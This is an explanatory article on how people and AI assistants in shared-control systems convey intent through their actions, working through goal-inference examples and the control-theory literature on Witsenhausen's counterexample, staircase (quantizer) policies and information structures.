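# Signaling through actions when people and AI systems share control

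## What does it mean to share control, and to signal through an action?

In shared control, a person and an automated partner steer the same system, such as a robot arm, a car or a surgical instrument. The term dates from the early 1970s, when engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory were building space systems that observed an operator's inputs, inferred the task and acted on it, according to the 2026 review *Shared Control/Autonomy* by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues. "Shared autonomy" came into robotics about twenty years later, and researchers now use the two terms more or less interchangeably.

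In most such systems, each party has information that the other lacks. The user of a robot arm knows what they want it to do, while the software may have a more exact reading of the gripper's position. An action by either party moves the system and also gives the other party evidence about what the actor knows or wants. Signaling means choosing an action partly to provide that evidence.

Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a typical shared-control system in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*. A user moves a robot arm with a joystick, perhaps to open an oven or pick up a sponge, without telling the software which. A large language model proposes a list of likely goals from a description of the scene. The software works out a motion toward each goal and compares it with the user's push on the joystick. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of a goal is proportional to its old probability times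 the likelihood of the push under that goal. The likelihood is proportional to exp[β(cos + 1)], where cos is the cosine of the angle between the push and the motion for that goal, and β sets how strongly each push changes the probabilities.

Suppose the oven lies 30 degrees to the left of straight ahead and the sponge 30 degrees to the right, both goals start out equally likely, and β is 1. A push aimed exactly at the oven has a cosine of 1 with the oven motion and 0.5 with the sponge motion. Each such push multiplies the odds on the oven by about 1.65, so the probability the software assigns to the oven rises from 0.50 to 0.62, 0.73 and 0.82. The system of Fu and colleagues starts helping only when the probability of one goal passes 0.8, which happens here on the third push. If the user's push points away from every candidate motion, the software gives no help. Twelve people who tried the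 system finished tasks about as often and as fast as with the joystick alone, but they spent less time operating the joystick. Eleven of them preferred the system to the alternatives.

### Three ways to divide the steering

At every instant, the arm in this example blends two commands by executing α times the assistant's plus (1 − α) times the user's, where α is between 0 and 1. Fu and colleagues keep α at 0 until the belief passes the threshold and then raise it only to 0.1, so that the user can always override. Other designs tie α to the software's confidence, including the one in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026), where the assistant's command is itself an average of the motions toward all candidate goals, weighted by each goal's probability. A known weakness of blending is that neither the user nor the software evaluates the combined command.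 If the user steers left around a post and the software steers right, the average can send the arm straight into it.

The two parties can also take turns, which engineers call traded control. The main design question is what triggers a handover. Some systems fix the handovers in advance, for instance by giving the surgeon every suturing step. The surgeon then has to do those steps even when the robot could have done them. Other systems hand over when the robot's confidence drops, or let the robot finish a task once it is confident enough about the rest. Among 195 papers from 2020 to 2024, Hagenow and colleagues counted 32 that blend inputs and 12 that trade control.

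A third arrangement is for one party to propose an action and the other to decide on it. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) divides this process into a proposal, an evaluation and a resolution. It also distinguishes advice, which the person may accept or ignore, from a request for authorization, in which the robot asks for approval before acting. The same proposal can have different effects depending on how attentive the operator is. If a robot suggests crossing a bridge, an attentive operator may consider the suggestion and answer yes or no, while an inattentive one may not respond, which triggers a fallback. In a companion work, *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026), the robot takes this into account when planning, so it may delay, seek confirmation or go ahead alone as the operator's engagement declines.

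For signaling, these arrangements differ mainly in what each party sees of the other's choices. When control is blended, the user sees a single motion that both contributed to, and at α = 0.1 the assistant's share may be hard to pick out. When control is traded, each party starts from the situation the other left. When proposals need approval, a refusal is evidence of what the evaluator wants, even without a stated reason.

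### Cues, signals and messages

A push on the joystick gives the software information whether or not the user means it to. An action that gives information but was not chosen for that purpose is a cue. Most goal-inference software treats everything the user does as a cue. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) explicitly states the assumption that users pursue a fixed goal and do not take the assistance into account.

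A signal is an action that the actor chose partly because of what it would tell the partner. In the oven example, the user can overshoot by pushing 60 degrees to the left instead of aiming at the oven. That push has a cosine of 0.87 with the oven motion and 0 with the sponge motion, a wider gap than the direct push produces, so the software's belief reaches 0.85 after two pushes instead of 0.82 after three. However, each push makes 13 percent less progress toward the oven. A user who overshoots to get help sooner is signaling, and the signaling incentive is the benefit of the earlier help minus the loss from slower progress. One test for a signal is whether the actor would still have chosen the action if the partner couldn't see it. The overshoot is a signal by this test, because the user would have no reason to overshoot with the software switched off.

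Help can be much more useful when it comes earlier. Javdani and colleagues had people use a joystick to line up a robot-held fork with one of three bites of food. A method that waited until it was confident of the user's choice took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold, and helped for only 31 percent of the time. Their own method helps during this wait by moving toward all the bites at once while the user's choice is still unclear.

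It is harder to establish whether people signal to such software. In a grasping experiment with ten participants, Javdani and colleagues found that some users changed strategy under continuous assistance. They let the robot do most of the work and pushed only enough to turn it toward the right object. Aronson and Short also say, in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024), that users change their behavior when assistance is present. In a robot study they describe in a second paper, *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (2024), people managed to pick up a cup even though the assistance drove the arm away from it. These findings count against the assumption that users ignore the assistant, but they do not prove signaling. A corrective push also moves the arm, so a user who cared only about the motion might push the same way.

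The robot can also influence the user. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), a user steers toward the worse of two bottles on a table. The robot estimates how likely the user is to switch, and if the chance is good, it keeps moving toward the better bottle to indicate an alternative goal. A robot's motion gives the user cues even when it isn't meant to, but these cues are often poor. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) points out that users cannot tell what goal the robot has inferred unless its motion shows it.

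A message, unlike a cue or a signal, travels over an explicit channel, a separate means of communication that does not itself move the system. In the study by Fu and colleagues, users of one rival system stated their goal aloud ("open the cabinet"). That system succeeded less often than Fu and colleagues' own, which inferred goals from the joystick, even on tasks for which they had fine-tuned the rival with extra demonstrations. The comparison does not show that joystick movements convey goals better than words, because the two systems also generated their assistance differently, and users complained that the speech-driven one resisted their inputs. The assistant can also send messages to the user. *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (2020) reports on an augmented-reality display of the assistant's goal and planned path, which made users more willing to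 hand over control.

A good explicit channel, such as speech, sometimes makes signaling through actions unnecessary. But Javdani and colleagues note that goals often lie on a continuum, such as exactly where to set down an object or how large a bite to cut, and that people cannot specify such goals precisely in words.

### Policies, costs and information structures

Describing how strong a signaling incentive is requires terms from decentralized control, the branch of control theory that deals with several decision-makers who hold different information. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each thing a party may have observed. The user's policy in the oven example might be "if I want the oven, push left". A cost is a number assigned to each combination of circumstances and actions, and it might measure seconds, effort or distance from a target. Because circumstances vary, theorists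 judge a pair of policies by its expected cost, the average over everything that might happen.

Private information is what one party knows and the other does not, here the user's goal. Observation noise is random error in what a party sees. A sensor measuring a true position x may report y = x + v, where v is the error. The information structure specifies what each party knows when it acts, so it depends on timing. In the model of Javdani and colleagues, the robot sees the user's latest push before it chooses its own command. If it had to choose at the same instant, it would face a different problem, even with the same arm and goals.

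Parties with the same objective but different information face a team problem. Mahajan and Mannan (2014), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, contrast this with game theory, where each player has their own objective. In a team problem, no one has a reason to bargain or deceive for private advantage, and the difficulty is coordinating people or machines who cannot see what their partners see. Mahajan, Martins and colleagues (2012), in *Information Structures in Optimal Decentralized Control*, define signaling within this theory as communication through control actions.

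Two sensible policies can work badly together even when the user and the assistant share an objective. In a simplified version of the oven and sponge example, the user is equally likely to want either object. The user starts with either a plain forward push, which has no penalty, or a wide swing to the left, which has a penalty of 1. The assistant then reaches for one of the objects or waits. The penalty is 0 for reaching for the correct object, 10 for reaching for the wrong one, and 4 for waiting, because the user then has to do all the work.

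Suppose the user always pushes forward and the assistant always waits. The expected cost is 4, and neither can lower it by changing only their own policy. The user's push is the same for both goals, so the assistant learns nothing from it, and guessing would raise the expected cost to 5. The swing wouldn't help the user, since the assistant waits either way. Each policy is a best response to the other, meaning it has the lowest expected cost given what the partner does. Control theorists call such a pair person-by-person optimal.

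Now suppose the user swings left for the oven and pushes forward for the sponge, and the assistant reaches accordingly. The assistant is always right, and half the time the user incurs a cost of 1, so the expected cost is 0.5. The user has to swing for at least one goal for the assistant to tell them apart, so no other pair does better and this one is jointly optimal. But moving from the first pair to this one requires both parties to change at once.

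The shortfall has no upper limit. If the costs of waiting and of a wrong reach are a thousand times higher, the first pair is still person-by-person optimal, but its expected cost is 4,000, while the second's stays at 0.5. Mahajan and Mannan state the general result that person-by-person optimal policies can do arbitrarily worse than the joint optimum. The example also shows why we have to search over whole policies and not single actions to find a joint optimum, since the forward push means "sponge" only because the user would have swung left for the oven.

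### The linear-quadratic-Gaussian setting

Much of the theory of signaling starts from a well-understood special case, the linear-quadratic-Gaussian setting. In this setting, the system responds in proportion to actions (linear), the penalty grows with the square of the error and of the effort (quadratic), and all uncertainty follows bell curves (Gaussian). Under these conditions, the best policy for a single controller that remembers everything it has seen and done is linear, meaning that its actions are proportional to its observations.

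A one-step version shows why. Suppose a position x varies around zero with variance 4, and the controller observes y = x + v, where the noise v has variance 1. The controller chooses a correction u to minimize the expected value of (x + u)² + u², the squared final error plus the squared effort. The best estimate of x is 4/(4 + 1) times the observation, or 0.8y. This expected value is smallest when u is minus half that estimate, so the best policy is u = −0.4y. Over many steps, the controller keeps a running estimate that is a linear function of all past observations, and acts in proportion to it.

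No part of this policy serves to convey information. The variance of the estimation error is 0.8 here whatever the controller does, because the controller stores its own corrections and can subtract their effect from its next observation. It has no partner to inform, and its memory already holds anything it could signal to itself for later use. Without this memory, the conclusion can fail, as Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1968 with a two-step counterexample in which a nonlinear policy beats every linear one.

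For problems that are not linear, quadratic and Gaussian, the usual general model is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Several agents act on one changing state, each chooses its actions from its own partial observations, and all receive the same reward. With a single agent, the model reduces to an ordinary POMDP, which Javdani and colleagues used. In their model, only the robot makes decisions, and it treats the user as a source of evidence whose behavior is fixed, so the user cannot signal. In a Dec-POMDP, the user also has a policy to optimize. Assistance games, in which only the person knows the shared objective, build on this model.

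## Why would a controller pay to be understood?

In Witsenhausen's counterexample, two controllers try to bring a single number, the state, to zero in two moves. The state starts at a random position x₀, which follows a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ. The first controller sees x₀ exactly and adds a correction u₁, which takes the state to x₁ = x₀ + u₁. The second controller sees only y = x₁ + v, where the noise v follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. It subtracts a correction u₂, so the state ends at x₂ = x₁ − u₂. Both controllers want to minimize the same expected cost:

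J = E[k²u₁² + x₂²]

Here E is the expected value, and k² is the weight of the penalty on the first controller's effort. The second controller's effort has no penalty. In shared control, the first controller would be a user who knows exactly how far off the arm is but finds every push tiring, and the second would be a strong motor with a blurry camera.

If the second controller also knew x₀, the first would do nothing, the second would subtract x₀, and the cost would be zero. In *Review of the Witsenhausen Problem* (2008), the control theorist Yu-Chi Ho attributes the whole difficulty to the second controller not knowing x₀, since the problem otherwise meets the usual conditions for linear policies to be optimal. The second controller can learn about x₀ only from its blurred view of x₁, which the first controller sets.

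Witsenhausen himself found the best policy for the second controller. Whatever the first controller's policy, the second should subtract its best estimate of x₁, which is the average of the values x₁ could have, weighted by their probability given y. The expected cost is then the first controller's effort (k² times the average of u₁²) plus the estimation error (the average squared difference between x₁ and the second controller's estimate). The hard part is choosing the first controller's policy to minimize this sum.

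### The best linear policies

Most numerical work uses k = 0.2 and σ = 5. At these values, moving the state by 5 units, one standard deviation of the starting position, costs 0.04 × 25 = 1.

If the first controller does nothing, the second has to estimate a number with variance 25 from an observation whose noise has variance 1. Its average squared error is 25/26, or about 0.96. If the first controller cancels the state, its expected effort is 0.04 × 25 = 1, and the second controller has nothing to do.

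A linear policy lies between these extremes. It multiplies the state by a gain λ, so that x₁ = λx₀, where λ = 1 means doing nothing and λ = 0 means canceling everything. Its cost is

J(λ) = (1 − λ)² + 25λ²/(1 + 25λ²)

where the first term is effort and the second is estimation error. Going halfway is worse than either extreme, because λ = 0.5 gives 0.25 + 0.86 = 1.11. The first controller has paid for a substantial move, but the state still varies much more than the noise, so the second controller's error has hardly fallen.

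The cost J is lowest near the two ends. Setting its slope to zero gives the gains λ = (1 ± √(1 − 4k²))/2, which are about 0.96 and 0.04. Both give a cost of exactly 1 − k² = 0.96. Almost all of this cost is estimation error at the higher gain and effort at the lower gain.

Like the "push forward and wait" pair in the oven example, the best linear policies are person-by-person optimal, as Ho notes, so neither controller can get below 0.96 by changing only its own policy.

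### Moving the state to one of two levels

Witsenhausen proposed a policy that uses only the sign of x₀. The first controller moves the state to +5 if x₀ is positive and to −5 if x₀ is negative. He took the idea from a version of the problem that he could solve exactly, in which x₀ has only two equally likely values.

The second controller now knows that x₁ is either +5 or −5, and its noisy reading almost always reveals which. Suppose x₀ is 3. The first controller moves the state up by 2, at a cost of 0.04 × 4 = 0.16. If the noise is 0.7, the second controller sees 5.7, concludes that the state is 5, and subtracts 5. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favor of +5 given a reading y are e¹⁰ʸ to 1, so the best estimate is 5·tanh(5y), which switches smoothly but quickly from −5 to +5. Even at y = 0.5, the odds are 148 to 1 and the estimate is 4.93.

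The first controller's expected effort depends on the average distance between x₀ and zero, which is 5√(2/π), or about 3.99. The average squared move is 25 − 2 × 5 × 3.99 + 25, or about 10.1, and multiplying it by 0.04 gives an expected effort of 0.404. The estimation error adds 0.00002. The first controller's effort is about 0.40 higher than under the linear policy with gain 0.96, and the second controller's error is about 0.96 lower.

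Some moves look counterproductive on their own. When x₀ is 0.1, the state is almost exactly at both controllers' target, yet the first controller pushes it to 5 at a cost of 0.96. It does this because the second controller cannot tell 0.1 from 1 or −1, and would otherwise adjust the state in response to noise. The push is a signal because the first controller would never make it without a partner to inform.

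Both controllers have to adopt the new policies together. If the first controller moves the state to ±5 while the second still uses its linear policy and subtracts 0.96y, the total cost rises to about 1.37. If instead the second controller expects two levels but the first still uses the gain of 0.96, the cost is about 9.7. An engineer who designs both controllers can install both policies at once.

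The levels ±5 are farther apart than necessary. The effort is smallest when the levels are at ±3.99, where each level's distance from zero equals the average distance of x₀ from zero. This change, which Bansal and Başar introduced in 1987, reduces the effort from 0.404 to 0.363. The second controller confuses the levels more often because they are now 8 units apart instead of 10, but its error is still only 0.0016. *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Kron, Gattami and colleagues, 2012) gives stage-by-stage costs that total 0.365.

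### Staircases with more levels

With only two levels, some starting positions require large moves. If x₀ is 12, the first controller has to move the state back about 8 units, at a cost of about 2.6. Adding levels shortens these moves. Engineers call a staircase-shaped policy like this, which moves the state to one of a few separated levels, a quantizer. The second controller can infer from the choice of level roughly where the state started and exactly where it is now.

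A rough calculation shows how far apart the levels should be. Suppose they are evenly spaced at a distance d, and the first controller always moves the state to the nearest one. The average squared move is about d²/12, so the effort is about 0.04d²/12. The second controller picks the level nearest to its reading, which is the wrong one when the noise exceeds d/2 in either direction. Each such mistake adds a penalty of about d².

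With a spacing of d = 6, effort is 0.12 and mistakes add about 0.10, for a total of 0.22. With d = 8, mistakes almost disappear, but effort rises to 0.21 and the total is again 0.22. The best spacing is about 6.8, where effort is 0.154 and mistakes add 0.031, for a total of about 0.185. At this spacing, the second controller misreads the level about once in 1,500 attempts.

Two refinements account for much of the remaining improvement to about 0.167. The second controller can use the weighted average instead of picking the nearest level, which helps when the reading falls between two levels. The first controller can also stop slightly short of each level. If it goes 96 percent of the way, it saves about 0.012 in effort, while the small differences that remain add only about 0.006 to the estimation error. A small shortfall always helps, because the saving is roughly proportional to the shortfall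 and the added error is proportional to its square. Plotted as a graph, this policy is a staircase whose steps slope gently upward, the same shape Kron and colleagues found in their best solutions.

Costs for the case k = 0.2 and σ = 5:

| First controller's policy | Effort | Estimation error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the state | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Do nothing | 0.000 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
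| Linear, gain 0.04 | 0.918 | 0.042 | 0.960 |
| Linear, gain 0.96 | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| Two levels, ±5 | 0.404 | 0.000 | 0.404 |
| Two levels, ±3.99 | 0.363 | 0.002 | 0.365 |
| Seven sloped levels | 0.132 | 0.035 | 0.167 |
| Eight sloped levels | 0.135 | 0.032 | 0.167 |

### The search for the best policy

Researchers needed more than thirty years to improve on the two-level policy and reach 0.167. Deng and Ho reached about 0.19 in 1999 with four levels. In 2001, Baglietto, Parisini and Zoppoli trained a small neural network to represent the policy, got 0.1701, and were the first to show that the steps should slope. In the same year, Lee, Lau and Ho reached 0.1673 with seven levels. *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* (Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous, 2020) places these levels at 0, ±6.5, ±13.2 and ±19.9, close to the spacing in the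 rough calculation above.

Improvements since 2001 have lowered the cost by only about a quarter of one percent. Li, Marden and Shamma reached 0.16708 in 2009, and Kron and colleagues reached 0.166925 in 2012. The lowest published figure, 0.166897, comes from Tseng's *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives* (2019). Tseng's solver is a faster and more general version of an algorithm that Tseng and Tang published in 2017, and it found policies very close to those the earlier algorithm found. Ho reports that in 2007 he, Zhao and Jia found a simpler policy that takes about a thirtieth as many bits to store as the 2001 solution and has a cost at most 5 percent higher.

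Some later work is more interesting for its methods than for its added numerical precision. Many earlier searches had assumed a particular kind of policy, so the staircase might have been a product of that assumption. Kron and colleagues assumed no shape. They started at k = 3, where effort is penalized so heavily that the first controller should do almost nothing, and lowered k in stages to 0.2. At each stage, they optimized each controller's policy in turn while holding the other fixed. Steps appeared by themselves when k reached 0.4 to 0.6.

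Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose (2014), in *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, started from a highly randomized policy. As they gradually removed the randomness, new steps split off one at a time. They found a fifth step on each side of zero, but it lowered the cost by only 0.0000003 because it matters only when the state starts about five standard deviations from zero.

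### Why the problem is so hard

Wu and Verdú, in *Witsenhausen's Counterexample: A View from Optimal Transport Theory* (2011), rewrote the problem in a form that explains both the value of signaling and the difficulty of the search. Instead of asking where the first controller should send each starting position, they ask what probability distribution x₁ should have. If P is the distribution of x₀ and Q is the distribution of x₁, the lowest possible cost is

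J* = min over Q of { k²W₂²(P, Q) + mmse(Q) }

The first term comes from optimal transport, the theory of the cheapest way to move goods from suppliers to customers. W₂²(P, Q) is the smallest average squared distance the first controller must move the state to turn distribution P into distribution Q. In the second term, mmse(Q) is the smallest average squared error possible when estimating x₁ from the noisy reading. The first controller can therefore accept a larger first term to reach a distribution that makes x₁ easier to estimate.

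A linear policy always turns a bell curve into another bell curve. Of all distributions with a given variance, a bell curve takes the least effort to reach from another bell curve, but it is also the hardest for the second controller to estimate through Gaussian noise. A quantizer takes more effort but concentrates the state at a few separate points, which the second controller can tell apart.

This form also shows why the search is difficult. A mixture of two distributions is at least as hard to estimate as the two are on average, so the second term is concave in Q. The first term is convex, so their sum can have many local minima, and a search that only moves downhill can end up in the wrong one. The usual first-order condition for a minimum does not help much, since linear policies satisfy it too. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (Telsang, Djouadi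 and Charalambous, 2025) derives a pair of integral equations for person-by-person optimal policies, but person-by-person optimality does not guarantee the lowest overall cost.

Complexity theory gives another reason for the difficulty. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1986 that a discrete version of the problem is NP-complete, so an efficient method for solving every case would also lead to efficient methods for many other problems for which none is known. Their proof allows probability distributions other than the bell curves in Witsenhausen's original problem, so it does not establish how hard that problem is.

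Wu and Verdú proved that the best first policy is strictly increasing, so it cannot be a staircase with flat steps. They also proved that it cannot consist of straight sloping pieces. Staircases can come as close to the lowest cost as we like but never reach it.

In *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Lu and Li (2026) found the exact values of k and σ at which nonlinear policies begin to outperform linear ones. They also proved that, beyond this boundary, no optimal first policy is "tame". Tame functions include any function built from finitely many polynomials, roots, exponentials and logarithms, and a bounded tame function eventually stops going up and down. But under an optimal policy, the ratio of x₁ to x₀ keeps fluctuating no matter how far from zero the state starts, as it would on an endless staircase. The exact optimum therefore has no ordinary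 formula, though this does not limit how good an approximation can be.

### How much worse linear policies can be

In the standard case, the best linear policy has almost six times the cost of the best known staircase policy. Mitter and Sahai proved in 1999 that this ratio can grow without bound as the problem's parameters change. Wu and Verdú state the result as a limit in which σ grows and k shrinks as 1/σ.

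Under these conditions, canceling the state always costs 1, and the best linear policy costs 1 − k², which approaches 1. Using two levels at ±σ costs about 0.40 however large σ becomes, because the squared length of the moves grows as fast as the cost per squared unit falls. Using more levels lowers the total cost further. The spacing between levels has to be large compared with the noise, which still has a standard deviation of 1, but it does not have to grow in proportion to σ. As σ grows, the first controller can add levels at nearly the same spacing, so its moves remain short while the cost per squared unit falls toward zero.

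*The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (Grover, Park and Sahai, 2010) gives an example with k = 0.01 and σ = 500. The best linear policy has a cost close to 1. A staircase policy with levels 9.92 units apart has an effort of about 0.00082 and an estimation error of about 0.00007. The total is 0.00089, less than a thousandth of the linear cost. This staircase has about 300 levels within three standard deviations of zero. With only two levels, the cost would be about 9, far worse than the linear policy.

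Signaling doesn't always help. With k = 1 and σ = 1, Telsang and colleagues report a cost of 0.42 for the best linear policies and 0.85 for Witsenhausen's two-level policy. Effort is weighted 25 times as heavily as in the standard case, and levels at ±1 are too close together to distinguish through the noise.

### How close staircases come to the optimum

A numerical search can show that a policy is good, but it can't rule out a much better one. For that, we need a lower bound, a cost that no pair of policies can beat. *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* (Grover and Sahai, 2010) gives a fairly simple one based on information theory.

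Suppose the first controller's average squared move is P. The standard deviation of x₁ is then at most σ + √P, which limits how much information about x₀ can get through the noise. As a result, no estimate of x₀ based on y can have an average squared error below

κ = σ²/((σ + √P)² + 1)

The second controller needs to know x₁, not x₀, but the two typically differ by only √P. A very good estimate of x₁ would therefore also be a better estimate of x₀ than the bound allows. So the estimation error for x₁ is at least (√κ − √P)² whenever √κ is larger than √P. Adding the effort k²P and minimizing over P gives a lower bound on the total cost. In the standard case, this bound is about 0.028, a sixth of the best known cost.

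This bound becomes too weak when k is very small and σ very large. A single noise value can be much larger than is typical, and a controller that gets only one reading cannot average out such errors. Grover, Park and Sahai derived a stronger bound that accounts for these large errors. They then proved that the cost of using evenly spaced levels is at most a constant multiple of the optimum for all k and σ. For Witsenhausen's original problem, they calculated that this multiple is at most 8. In the example with k = 0.01, the lower bound is 0.00032, so the staircase's cost is less than three times the optimum.

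Their result also covers the case where the state is a list of numbers rather than a single number. The levels become the points of a lattice, a regular grid in several dimensions, and the first controller moves the state to the nearest point. A factor of 8 is too loose to determine which staircase is best. But linear policies can be worse than the optimum by any factor, so the result still shows that a simple, regular set of signals achieves most of the improvement possible through signaling.

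### Is the problem contrived?

At a 2009 symposium at MIT, the control theorist John Doyle questioned whether Witsenhausen's problem was relevant to real engineering. He objected, among other things, that the controllers communicate through the state only because the problem gives them no other way. In practice, an engineer could often install a communication link. Rotkowitz and Lall had shown that a perfectly reliable, very fast link with unlimited capacity makes linear policies optimal again, both in Witsenhausen's problem and in others.

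Grover and Sahai reply that real links are never perfect, and that signaling through the state can remain valuable when a link is noisy. They cite Martins, who found cases where nonlinear policies that ignore the link do better than linear policies that use it.

Suppose that, in the standard case, a link gives the second controller a separate reading of x₀, also with noise of standard deviation 1. The link lowers the cost of the best linear policies from 0.96 to about 0.41, but a staircase policy without any link has a cost of only 0.167. When the first controller reports x₀ in a linear way, most of the message describes the state's rough position, which the second controller can already observe. Grover and Sahai add that for any link with finite capacity, there are cases in which signaling policies beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor.

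Doyle also objected to the mathematical assumptions. Real noise rarely follows a bell curve exactly, and the squared cost is a convention. Rotkowitz had shown that linear policies are optimal under a different criterion, the induced norm, which is the largest possible ratio of the combined size of the final error and effort to the size of the disturbances that caused them. This criterion requires no assumptions about the noise or the starting position, so the need to signal might result from how Witsenhausen set up the problem.

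Grover and Sahai answer that a design based on the induced norm must allow for disturbances of any size, whereas engineers usually know roughly how large the noise can be. That knowledge is enough to make signaling worthwhile. Suppose the noise is equally likely to take any value between −√3 and √3, with the same variance as before. If the levels are 2√3 (about 3.5) units apart, the second controller never misreads them. With k = 0.2 and σ = 5, the average cost is about 0.04, compared with 0.96 for the best linear pair.

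Signaling can also lower the cost when we judge policies by their worst case instead of their average. Suppose the starting position can be anything, but the noise still cannot exceed √3. A linear first controller then has to leave the state alone, because any other gain makes its effort unlimited for distant starting positions. The second controller has to subtract its reading y, so the final error equals the noise, and the worst cost is 3. With the staircase, the second controller makes no error and the first never moves the state by more than √3, so the worst cost is 3k². For k = 0.2, this is 0.12. The linear cost is 25 times as large, and this ratio grows without limit as k approaches zero.

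## Which divisions of knowledge create the incentive, and which remove it?

In Witsenhausen's problem, the first controller has a reason to signal because its action changes what the second controller sees, and the second controller doesn't know what the first one knew. Control theorists classify information structures by whether both conditions can hold together. *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies* (Saldi, Yüksel and Linder, 2015) gives the standard definitions. It treats every action as the choice of a separate agent, so a controller that acts ten times counts as ten agents.

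An information structure is classical if each agent knows everything that all earlier agents knew. It is partially nested if each agent knows everything known by the earlier agents whose actions affect its observations. Every classical structure is therefore partially nested. A structure that is not partially nested is nonclassical.

These definitions concern abstract controllers. The following examples with people and AI systems are interpretations of them, not cases from the control literature.

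- **Classical:** A ship's officer sets a course using radar and charts. A steering program then adjusts the rudder, using the same radar and charts, a record of the officer's orders and some newer readings. The officer has no private wishes about the route, so the program knows everything the officer knew.
- **Partially nested:** A farmer waters the north field after checking the soil there, while an AI system waters the south field using its own sensor. Neither sees the other's reading, and neither can affect it. In the evening, a second program adjusts the pump that serves both fields, and it has both readings. The structure is not classical, because the first AI system never learns what the farmer knew.
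- **Nonclassical:** The user of a robot arm pushes the joystick toward an oven. The software sees the push but doesn't know the user's goal.

Better sensors would not change the last example. The software may already track the arm's position more exactly than the user does, but it detects the effect of the user's choice and not the reason for it. The same is true of any assistant that observes a person's actions without access to the person's goal.

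### Why nesting removes the reason to signal

*Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems* (Ho and Chu, 1972) introduced partially nested structures and showed how to simplify them. In the ship example, the program's new reading depends partly on the officer's last order. But the program has the officer's observations and policy, so it can calculate the order exactly and subtract its effect from the reading. The remainder depends only on wind, waves and sensor noise. A different order would change the reading without making it more informative, so the officer would do worse by departing from the otherwise best order to inform the program.

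Repeating this subtraction for each agent produces a static team, in which no agent's action affects what another observes. The economist Roy Radner had already shown how to solve static teams with quadratic costs and Gaussian uncertainty. Suppose a position x has variance 4, and two controllers each see it with separate noise of variance 1. They choose corrections u₁ and u₂ at the same time to minimize the expected value of (x + u₁ + u₂)² + 0.2u₁² + 0.2u₂².

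If the second controller uses −a times its reading y₂, the first controller's best estimate of both x and y₂ is 0.8y₁. The first controller therefore expects an error of 0.8(1 − a)y₁ to remain. Because effort is penalized, it corrects only part of this error, with u₁ = −0.8(1 − a)y₁/1.2. The problem is symmetric, so both controllers use the same fraction, which gives a = 0.4.

This pair of policies is person-by-person optimal. In the oven example, such a pair could be far from the best, but in this static team it must be the best. Averaging the actions of any two pairs of policies gives a third pair whose cost is no higher than the average of their costs. The cost is therefore shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point. Witsenhausen's problem lacks this property because changing the first controller's policy also changes what the second controller sees.

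Together, the two steps give the theorem, usually credited to Ho and Chu, that a partially nested linear-quadratic-Gaussian team has a unique optimal policy and that this policy is linear (*Optimal Decentralized State-Feedback Control with Sparsity and Delays*, 2013).

The first step, the reduction to a static team, applies more widely than the theorem as a whole. Ho and Chu note that it works for any cost function. It also doesn't require Gaussian uncertainty or linear observations, provided that each agent can undo the effects of earlier actions. Nesting can therefore remove the signaling incentive even when the best policies are not linear.

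However, the reduction assumes that the agents have agreed on their policies in advance and don't choose at random. People rarely follow a rule that their software knows exactly. Even an assistant with access to all of a person's data could learn from an action how that person weighs the data, so the person could still have a reason to signal.

### When the best signal is linear

A nonclassical structure makes signaling possible, but does not guarantee that nonlinear policies are better. Lu and Li report that in 1987 Bansal and Başar studied a family of problems with the same information structure as Witsenhausen's, and proved that linear policies are optimal if the cost contains no product of the two decisions. The final penalty in Witsenhausen's problem, (x₀ + u₁ − u₂)², expands to include such a product, −2u₁u₂.

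The product disappears if the second controller must recover the starting position x₀ instead of the current position x₁. The cost is then k²u₁² + (x₀ − u₂)². In the standard case, with k = 0.2 and σ = 5, the first controller's best policy multiplies the state by about 1.37. A state that starts at 3 moves to about 4.1, which makes its starting position easier to estimate despite the noise. The expected cost is 0.66, compared with 0.96 if the first controller does nothing.

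This move is a signal, because the first controller would have no reason to make it if the second could not see the result. Linear policies can therefore signal, so proving that they are optimal doesn't by itself show that there is no incentive to signal.

A staircase policy cannot do better than a linear one here. If x₁ has variance S, information theory implies that no estimate of x₀ can have an average squared error below σ²/(1 + S). A linear policy reaches this limit, and it also gives x₁ that variance with the least control effort.

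Rounding the state to a few levels discards detail that the partner would need to recover the starting state, x₀. But in Witsenhausen's problem, the partner only has to know x₁, so the first controller can simplify what the partner needs to learn. Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Implicit and explicit communication in decentralized control*, call x₁ an implicit message, meaning one that the sender's actions can change before the receiver gets it.

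### Where linear policies stop being optimal

Even with the product in the cost, linear policies are optimal for some values of k and σ. Lu and Li found exactly which ones. If σ is at most half the standard deviation of the noise, linear policies are optimal for every positive k. For larger σ, with the noise scaled to a standard deviation of 1, they are optimal when k is at least

k_c = (2 − q)√(1 − q²)

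where q is the number between 0 and 1 that satisfies σ²q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1.

In the standard case, q is about 0.0194 and the threshold is about 1.98. The usual value of k is 0.2, so the penalty on squared effort would have to be about 98 times as large for linear policies to become optimal. The threshold approaches 2 as σ grows but never reaches it. At σ = 5 and k = 2, just above the threshold, the first controller's best policy moves the state only about 0.04 percent of the way to zero.

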